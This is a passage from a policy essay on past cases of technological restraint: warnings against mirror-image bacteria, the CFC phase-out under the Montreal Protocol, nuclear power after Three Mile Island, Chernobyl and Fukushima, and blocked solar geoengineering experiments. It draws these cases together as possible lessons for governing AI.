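Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody can make one yet, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against trying and published a 299-page technical report explaining why.

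The scientists argue that immune systems, which often recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, might miss a mirror-image germ, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. Although most nutrients would be the wrong shape for it to eat, the scientists think a sturdy mirror germ could still survive and spread. But the news site KZ24 reports that British government science advisers also saw a possible weakness in mirror bacteria, which might be less able to infect ordinary cells.

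The scientists thought in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Several had hoped to build one themselves, but changed their minds because of their own analysis. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees with them, but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might expect. One difficulty is deciding which research to ban. Individual mirror-image molecules are harmless and may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so few scientists want to ban those. But each advance in making them could bring a whole mirror cell closer.

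By late 2026 institutions had mostly offered warnings and plans. KZ24 lists a warning from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a strategy published in July by the research organisation RAND for preventing the creation of mirror life, and a conference in Singapore on 28 September. Proposals include refusing to fund attempts, checking orders for unusual biological materials and limiting the help AI systems can give. None of these steps forbids building a mirror cell.

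Many of the scientists in these cases were willing to stop because of a plausible account of how things could go wrong, without an accident or even a good estimate of how likely one was. But they gave up very little. Berg's moratorium lasted seven months and the flu researchers' pause about a year. The norm against gene-edited babies held for only three years before He Jiankui broke it. Mirror life has been the easiest to renounce so far, because nobody can make it and no company is waiting to sell it.

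## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a treaty based on measurement

In June 1974, four weeks before Paul Berg and his colleagues published their letter on recombinant DNA, two chemists in California published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Unlike recombinant DNA, CFCs were already a large business. They were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans.

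### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

CFCs reach the stratosphere because almost nothing lower down breaks them apart. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. The Californian chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that strong ultraviolet light high in the stratosphere would split chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to start again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules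 before it ends up in a harmless compound.

### Restrictions based on a theory

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone when Americans began to give up CFC spray cans. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in them, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC spray cans. The federal government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and Canada and a few other countries took similar steps. Spray can manufacturers could switch fairly easily to other gases, such as butane, as Time later noted. But DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), a study of the company's ethics.

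DuPont had asked for two or three years of research before any regulation. It also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. Companies rarely say in advance what would change their minds, as DuPont did here, but it reserved the right to decide which evidence was reputable.

For several years the evidence got weaker. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer eventually, but by 1983 it had cut its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols, but dropped the plan under President Reagan. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs grew enough to offset the decline in aerosol use.

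Diplomats still kept negotiating. In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, promising to do research and share information. They could not agree on any cuts. Each side proposed what it had already done at home. The United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban aerosols, while the Europeans wanted a ceiling on production capacity.

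### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Scientists had expected a slow thinning over many decades, and no model had predicted such a loss. An American satellite had been recording the same low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

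Scientists had three main explanations for the hole. Chlorine might be destroying the ozone, winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below, or solar activity might be producing nitrogen compounds that attack ozone. These explanations led to different predictions, so researchers could test them by sampling the air inside the hole.

Environmental groups pressed for cuts in CFCs before scientists had established what caused the hole. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, said in 1986 that without immediate cuts there would be an emergency to "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's strategy, conclude that the hole triggered the political response even though its cause was still in dispute. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the talks never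 dealt with Antarctica and relied on models of the global ozone layer. Both accounts can be true, since the hole could put pressure on governments without being included in the models. But treaty talks had begun before the hole was discovered, and the United States was already facing a lawsuit over its failure to regulate CFCs, so governments might well have reached an agreement without the hole, though a weaker one.

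Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. On the same day an American research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide rose sharply just where ozone fell. Its flights that season settled what was causing the hole. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Harmless chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones on the surface of the cloud particles, and the reactive compounds destroy ozone very quickly when the sun returns in spring. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter.

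The aerosol bans, the Convention and the promise to halve CFCs all came before scientists had proved that CFCs were destroying ozone. But EPA officials said publicly in 1986 that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up. By that estimate, governments knew at Montreal that halving CFCs would not solve the problem. They agreed to a complete phase-out only in London in June 1990, after scientists had established the cause and measured ozone losses above populated countries.

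### Why states could agree

Fewer than six companies made most of the world's CFCs. Negotiators therefore had few opponents to win over, and the companies could expect to dominate the market for replacements. The cost to each buyer was small, because the CFC in a refrigerator accounted for little of its price.

American companies also had a commercial reason to want a treaty. They had lost a large part of their market in 1978, while European rivals went on selling CFCs for spray cans. With Congress and the EPA threatening to regulate again, they could at least expect an international agreement to bind their competitors too.

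The Protocol gave countries a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to take over the CFC business would have been unable to sell to its best customers.

Negotiators also made the treaty easy to tighten. Members review the science at least every four years, and if they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. These changes bind all members without new ratification. In 1992, members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996, earlier than planned. Being easy to tighten probably made the treaty easier to sign in 1987, because a government could accept a moderate cut without first winning the argument about a total ban.

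Developing countries got ten extra years, but that did not satisfy China and India, which had growing markets for refrigerators and had done little to cause the problem. Industrial countries were consuming more than 80 per cent of the CFCs. In London they agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching, and both China and India joined within about two years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027-29, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

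### The American estimates

The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, in 1985 dollars, according to figures the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out in 2007. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs.

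Estimates that run to 2165 depend heavily on how one values the lives of people not yet born, and these also depended on models whose forecasts had fallen from 16 per cent to 2 per cent in a few years. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the treaty would still have been worth its cost. The agency also estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion, for the same cost, if it made the cuts alone. The United States could therefore lead without much fear of being the only country to keep its promise, which is very unusual in treaty negotiations.

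Not everyone in the government was persuaded. In May 1987 the press reported that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, preferred that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. His opponents pointed out that this would not protect fish and crops.

### Whether DuPont already had a substitute

A popular explanation of the Montreal Protocol does not fit the dates well. It holds that DuPont had nothing to lose because it had already developed a profitable substitute for CFCs, which is more consistent with the company's commercial interests than with the order of events.

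DuPont spent $3-4 million a year on substitutes in the late 1970s and identified several candidates, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete. In the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss were shrinking and no new rules were expected, it spent nothing. It resumed the research after the discovery of the ozone hole. Smith shows that even while governments were negotiating, the share of CFC revenue that DuPont spent on research was less than half the company's average across its businesses. It reached that average only in 1988, after states had signed the treaty.

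In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company said there was no immediate hazard, but that scientists could not say what rate of growth would be safe. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". This was a fair description of the state of the research, although European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

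Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont saw an opportunity in regulation. CFCs were about 2 per cent of its sales and earned little. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them, but nobody would pay that price while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which counts against the suggestion that the company changed sides because they were running out.

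The EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, but DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. The company accepted the 50 per cent cut partly because Congress might have imposed something stricter. In early 1988 a group of senators reminded DuPont of its old promise and asked it to stop making CFCs, but it refused. *Du Pont*, a critical paper by Greenpeace, quotes its reply that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

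The panel published its findings on the Northern Hemisphere within weeks. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist who had served on the panel, and a colleague recommended that the company end nearly all CFC production. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It said it had based the decision on the science. The managers also knew that stricter rules were coming, and one vice-president wanted DuPont to get the credit for moving first.

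At that point DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioning, a compound called 134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont warned that if the substitutes were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze (the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). So the company committed to ending CFC production before it had a finished substitute, although it had good reason to expect one. It was also slow to stop, and was still making CFCs in 1995 because, it said, governments and customers needed them.

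The treaty was more a cause of the CFC substitutes than a result of them. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes a worldwide race to find replacements after governments had agreed to cut CFCs, with small firms competing against large ones. Some customers found that they did not need a new chemical. Electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water-based cleaners or stopped washing them, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

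### Results, and the state of the ozone layer

Every country has joined the Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades in the air. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites projections from the last full scientific assessment, in 2022. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

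The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The agency's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover this century. They calculate that the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

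A larger problem is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and found that this use had grown by 163 per cent since 2000, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by six to eleven years.

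Scientists can also detect some cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries claimed to have stopped making, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. This method requires enough stations, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the network is losing its ability to track the recovery. In November members failed to agree on how to run new stations.

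### What kind of trigger the hole was

When governments met in Montreal, the ozone hole had not caused a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. It had opened over a nearly empty continent, and skin cancers take decades to develop, so nobody could identify a victim. But measurements of the hole served as a warning, making people take seriously a much larger loss that had not happened. This case is clear evidence against the claim that only a catastrophe can end a profitable technology, though ending this one took a dramatic finding and a commercially viable alternative.

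Ozone loss was an unusually easy danger to measure. Everyone agreed on what to count, the Halley Bay record went back to the 1950s, and one aircraft could test the predictions of the rival theories. Even so, scientists' models failed to predict the hole. They were lucky that it formed where few people live and that the damage was reversible. Chemists could estimate a range of ozone losses from tonnes of CFCs. AI researchers can measure what systems do in tests, but they have no agreed way to estimate the probability of losing control from a test score. A government that waits for the AI equivalent of the 1987 flights may be waiting for a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

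## Nuclear power and solar geoengineering: slowed by public pressure, with and without accidents

Governments began to restrict CFCs before anyone had identified a victim. Nuclear power had victims and three famous accidents, and many people think these are why so few Western countries now build reactors. Nobody has tried solar geoengineering on a scale that could cause an accident, but opponents have stopped even small experiments. If the public restrains a technology only after it has done harm, opposition to nuclear power should have begun with the accidents, and geoengineering should have met almost no opposition.

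### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania grew into a partial meltdown because equipment failed and operators misread the situation. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas had started showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up.

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out that year and roughly 200,000 more later. In Japan, an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down.

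| Accident | Deaths | National decisions | International rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None known from radiation | Stricter American rules on training and emergencies; Swedish vote in 1980 to give up nuclear power eventually | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 43 confirmed from radiation by 2006; projections in the thousands | Italian referendum in 1987, then closure of all plants | Two binding conventions within five months |
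| Fukushima, 2011 | One confirmed from radiation; more than 1,200 from the evacuation | Phase-out in Germany; all reactors shut down in Japan, some only for a few years | A non-binding action plan |

Chernobyl's death toll depends on which deaths are counted. Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, cite the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which could firmly attribute 43 deaths to the accident by 2006, 28 among plant staff and emergency workers and 15 from thyroid cancer. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and the affected governments projected that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, and critics projected many more deaths. Such projections assume that even a tiny dose carries some risk, which scientists had already disputed in the debate over fallout from nuclear tests.

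At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate that the evacuation killed 1,232 people and that radiation will eventually kill about 130. Many of those who died in the evacuation were elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes. Whether to blame the accident for these deaths depends partly on how many people would have died if they had stayed.

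### Why only Chernobyl led to treaties

On 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to warn others quickly of an accident that may send radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries ask for help and give it.

Chernobyl had shown why such rules were needed. No treaty required the Soviet Union to report the accident, and it told nobody until workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected radiation two days later. Fallout had landed on many countries, and its source was clear. The agency already had Soviet and Western members and staff who could draft a treaty. It had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency help and information sharing in 1984 and 1985, so the diplomats had a text to start from. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, also wanted to repair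 his country's reputation.

The accident at Three Mile Island harmed no other country, and the United States could correct its own rules. In December 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the industry adopted similar inspections worldwide. These inspections are voluntary, but a company that does badly has to answer to the other companies.

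Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but only traces of its radiation reached other countries, and governments already had a duty to warn them. That left the harder question of how safe a reactor must be. Switzerland proposed a binding rule that new plants must be designed to prevent long-lasting contamination outside the site and that older plants should move towards the same standard. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

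Chernobyl therefore shows that a disaster can produce treaties quickly, but it is weak evidence that a disaster produces restraint, because neither convention closed a reactor or stopped anyone from building one. Governments agreed within months because they were promising little more than to notify each other of an accident.

### Whether the accidents caused the slowdown

Reactor orders in the United States fell before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only a handful a year from 1975 to 1978 and then none for three decades. They eventually cancelled nearly all the reactors they had ordered after 1973. The 1973 oil crisis had slowed growth in electricity demand, and high interest rates made it expensive to spend ten years building a plant.

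Construction costs were also rising. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a group that researches the future of AI, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Safety rules kept getting stricter, and regulators often changed them while a plant was half built. Three Mile Island accounts for part of the increase in time and cost, because reactors begun in the late 1970s were unfinished when the accident happened in 1979, and their builders had to meet the rules that followed. But the accident cannot explain why utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years earlier.

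AI Impacts is unsure why the rules grew so strict. Activists may have pushed for them in order to slow nuclear power down, or the regulator may have had no reason to care whether anyone built a plant. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued*, a later essay on several of its case studies, favours an explanation like the second. Regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and are rarely held responsible for what they refuse.

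Organised opposition was older still. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates it to 1964, when, after local protests, a utility gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco and close to the San Andreas fault. In the 1970s protesters in Wyhl, a German village, stopped a plant there, and their movement grew into national organisations, including the Green Party.

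Austrians rejected nuclear power without any accident. Austria had already built its first plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when 50.5 per cent of voters opposed switching it on in a referendum in November 1978. Some may have cared less about the reactor than about getting rid of the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. The margin was so narrow that they could have decided the result. But parliament then banned nuclear power, and Austria has kept the ban long after Kreisky left office. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, a year before Chernobyl.

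Accidents had a clearer effect in Italy and Germany. In a 1987 referendum, between 70 and 80 per cent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions, and Italy had closed its last plants by 1990. A later government planned to build new plants, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, describe how quickly German policy changed after Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After the accident, some 250,000 people protested, and the government suspended the extensions and took eight older reactors offline. By May it had decided to close all seventeen reactors by 2022, which was roughly the plan an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens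 had negotiated with the industry a decade before. Fukushima gave opponents the chance to bring that policy back. Without the accident, Merkel would probably have kept the reactors running.

Other countries saw the same accidents and kept building. France launched a huge programme in 1974 without a public or parliamentary debate, and it now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. South Korea built plants through the 1980s and 1990s without the cost increases seen elsewhere, although it scaled back its plans after Fukushima and a scandal over counterfeit parts. China stopped approving new plants five days after the tsunami, started again in October 2012, and has since built more reactors than any other country. Ukraine, where Chernobyl happened, banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later because it needed the electricity.

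An accident seems to matter most where an organised movement already opposes the technology and voters or coalition partners can force a decision. It can turn a temporary slowdown into a lasting one, as Three Mile Island probably did in the United States. AI Impacts points out that opponents would cite memorable accidents even if the accidents had changed no one's mind. That may be what happened in the American protests, but Fukushima does seem to have changed Merkel's mind, since she reversed her own policy within days.

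### What it cost to do without nuclear power

When people turn off a reactor, they usually burn fossil fuels instead. Kharecha and Hansen, both climate scientists, estimated how many people nuclear power had saved from air pollution. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have produced the world's nuclear electricity from 1971 to 2009. In their estimate, coal would have replaced reactors that ran at more than 65 per cent of capacity and natural gas would have replaced the rest, so about 95 per cent of the replacement electricity would have come from coal.

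They then multiplied the electricity by the number of deaths each fuel causes. Their average figures, which include deaths from mining and accidents, are 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. A large reactor makes about 7.5 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, replacing it with coal would kill around 210 people a year, and with gas around 20.

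Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. The number of deaths prevented is very rough, because the death rates they used for coal and gas could be four times too high or too low. The number of deaths caused may be much too high, because they assumed that tiny doses of radiation kill.

Replying to a critical comment by Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues, Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, denied assuming that nuclear power was the only serious alternative to fossil fuels or picking the worst estimates for coal. Coal is a reasonable guess for what would have replaced nuclear power in the period they studied, since wind and solar produced almost nothing. It is a worse guess for the future, and they describe their projection of up to 7 million lives saved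 by 2050 as an upper limit because renewables could replace many of the reactors. Their estimate also covers the reactors people built, so calculating the harm from restraint would require guessing how many more they would have built without it.

AI Impacts estimates that if new reactors replaced coal in supplying a fifth of US electricity, Americans would save about $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year, or about 2,000 lives if the reactors replaced gas. The financial savings depend on American companies learning to build reactors as cheaply as South Korean ones, and the number of lives saved depends on the cheaper plants being just as safe. Coal's share of US electricity had also fallen to about a fifth by 2022, so saving 20,000 lives a year would require the reactors to replace nearly all of it. The estimate is more convincing as a measure of what the country lost in the 1990s than of what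 it could gain now.

Germany provides better evidence, because it switched off working reactors on known dates. Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, when ten reactors closed, to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices and the weather. They ran it with and without the closures. In the model, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the closures cost Germans about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this cost came from deaths due to air pollution, which World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) puts at 1,100 a year. That implies a value of roughly $8 million per life, and a lower value would reduce the total considerably.

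The economists later lowered their estimate. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The size of the reduction should make us careful with any single figure, and no model can show for certain what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors. The government might have built wind farms more slowly, for instance. But the main finding did not change. According to Jarvis, policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 early deaths so far, or about 1,600 a year since 2011, which is more than the economists found.

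In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022), one of the three economists, suggests that people remember Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. He also admits that the benefits of closing reactors, such as having less waste to store, are hard to quantify. A voter who cares about more than the average number of deaths, and who would give up a lot to rule out evacuating a city, isn't simply making a mistake. But the government could have provided that protection with fewer deaths by closing the coal plants first.

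Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and imported fossil fuels, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell and colleagues compared changes in prices with deaths and found that as prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They calculate that if the same was true across the whole country, the higher prices caused more deaths within four years than the accident did.

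He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found extra deaths mainly on extremely hot days. They compared regions and periods with different government electricity-saving targets, and concluded that people had turned off their air conditioning more because officials asked them to than to save money. The two studies disagree about the season and about why people cut back, so neither death toll is certain, but both found that using less electricity killed people. The deaths were partly due to how suddenly Japan shut down its reactors, since a country that closes them over twenty years has time to build other sources of power.

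Together, these studies suggest that accidents led some countries to restrict nuclear power more than the evidence justified. These countries closed reactors in response to a disaster, though the disaster was poor evidence of whether closing them would save lives.

### The return to nuclear power

Several governments have since changed their minds. In December 2023 more than twenty countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and the World Bank agreed in June to finance nuclear projects again, according to Slashdot's *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost to Industry*. Sweden voted in 1980 to give up its reactors but now wants new ones. Japan had restarted fourteen reactors by the end of 2024. That same year, Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile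 Island. Its owner closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, and now plans to reopen it.

These governments changed policy as Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas expensive, deadlines for climate targets got closer, and data centres needed more electricity. Most had not learned anything new about reactor safety. Deschenes noticed the policy change as early as 2022, when South Korea put its phase-out on hold.

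Repealing a ban on nuclear power is much easier than rebuilding the industry. The first reactors begun and finished in the United States in decades, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. AI Impacts argues that restrictions on building reactors also stopped engineers from learning to build them cheaply, since costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. The high costs then became another reason not to build. Not every country has reversed its phase-out. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 and is dismantling them, and Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025. Governments could reverse the restrictions by changing the law, but they could not recover the lost decades of practice or undo the deaths from coal smoke.

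### Solar geoengineering and the experiment that never flew

The form of solar geoengineering closest to practical use would have aircraft release sulphur gases in the stratosphere, where they would form a thin, reflective haze of droplets like the one that follows a large volcanic eruption. Horton considers this the only method with a clear path to deployment (*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that advocates increasingly present such technologies as a possible emergency remedy for climate change.

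For a long time, most climate scientists would not write about solar geoengineering. According to the geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* series (2023), scientists published only one or two papers a year on it before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, argued for studying it, and by 2009 there were more than fifty papers a year. His support was enough to break the taboo on writing papers, but it did not end the resistance to outdoor experiments.

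A Harvard team planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would rise about 20 kilometres, release up to two kilograms of mineral powder, probably chalk, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. The team hoped chalk would damage the ozone layer less than sulphur does. Two kilograms of chalk could not have affected the climate or harmed anybody on the ground.

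The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any material. In February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard to cancel it. They complained that nobody had consulted them, and they regarded the technology itself as too dangerous to develop. At the end of March the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called it off. The balloon never flew, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

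Opponents feared that each successful experiment would make the next one seem more normal, until somebody used the technology. The scientists could easily assure them that the flight was harmless, but this did not address their fear, because they had no objection to the balloon itself.

British scientists had dropped a similar test in 2012, partly because of a patent dispute. They had planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon at a height of one kilometre. In 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city stopped them within weeks, and the council voted against letting them resume, although the city's consultants had found no significant risk to health.

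### What the world may have given up

AI Impacts estimates that solar geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and, by mid-century, would avoid $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in climate damage. Side effects such as weaker sunlight for solar panels might cost another $100 billion. If these estimates are even roughly right, the world is forgoing benefits far larger than the costs.

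No single actor would get such a good return, though. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on net. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with sea walls, and an oil company that tried geoengineering would face a furious public. AI Impacts admits in its later essay that it is therefore unclear how much temptation anyone has resisted. Another reason for doubt is that governments have not needed to decide, because the worst of the warming is still to come.

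AI Impacts thinks large countries have held back from solar geoengineering because nobody has done the research that would show the risks to be small. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so funders rarely pay for the research, and campaigners block the few experiments that scientists propose. AI Impacts does not think the usual objections explain the restraint. It doubts that geoengineering would do much to weaken efforts to cut emissions, since governments are not pursuing those very rationally anyway, and it notes that powerful countries often act without waiting for international rules.

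This explanation fits the history of SCoPEx but is hard to reconcile with the estimated gain of trillions. AI Impacts says geoengineering is much less risky than unchecked warming, but also that the research needed to establish its risks is missing. Geoengineering could change rainfall, and a failed monsoon could hurt hundreds of millions of people. Until somebody can rule that out, the estimate shows only what the world might gain if geoengineering goes well.

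### For and against a non-use agreement

In January 2022 Frank Biermann, a political scientist based in the Netherlands, and colleagues called for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would promise not to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. Hundreds of academics have since signed the proposal. They argue that no existing body could fairly decide how much to cool the planet, because some countries would gain from a given temperature and others would lose. They also fear that politicians and oil companies would use even the prospect of a technical fix as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

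Another danger is termination shock. The haze falls out of the air within a year or two, so people would have to keep renewing it for as long as the extra carbon dioxide stayed in the atmosphere. If a war or a political crisis stopped them, decades of hidden warming could return in a few years. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* explains why its writer has come to doubt even research, for a different reason. Keeping the technology for an emergency assumes that everyone would recognise the emergency, but he sees no clear point at which warming becomes bad enough to count as one, and he thinks public debate already exaggerates the damage.

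Supporters of research reply that warming may force the decision on governments regardless of what academics sign. In 2023, James Hansen and more than sixty other scientists called for more research. They want the world to know what spraying would do in case a desperate government ever starts. A ban on experiments would also stop the careful scientists who publish their results, leaving the field to people who don't. This objection is persuasive for small experiments, which are harmless and could just as easily show that the idea doesn't work. It is weaker against a promise not to deploy the technology, because a government can make that promise and still fund research.

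Governments have not adopted the proposal. In 2010, members of the UN biodiversity convention asked one another to avoid geoengineering except in small studies, but the decision is not binding and the United States is not a member. At a UN environment meeting in early 2024, Switzerland proposed creating a group of experts to study the subject. Several African countries wanted a non-use agreement instead, others wanted neither, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal.

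### Bans and private ventures

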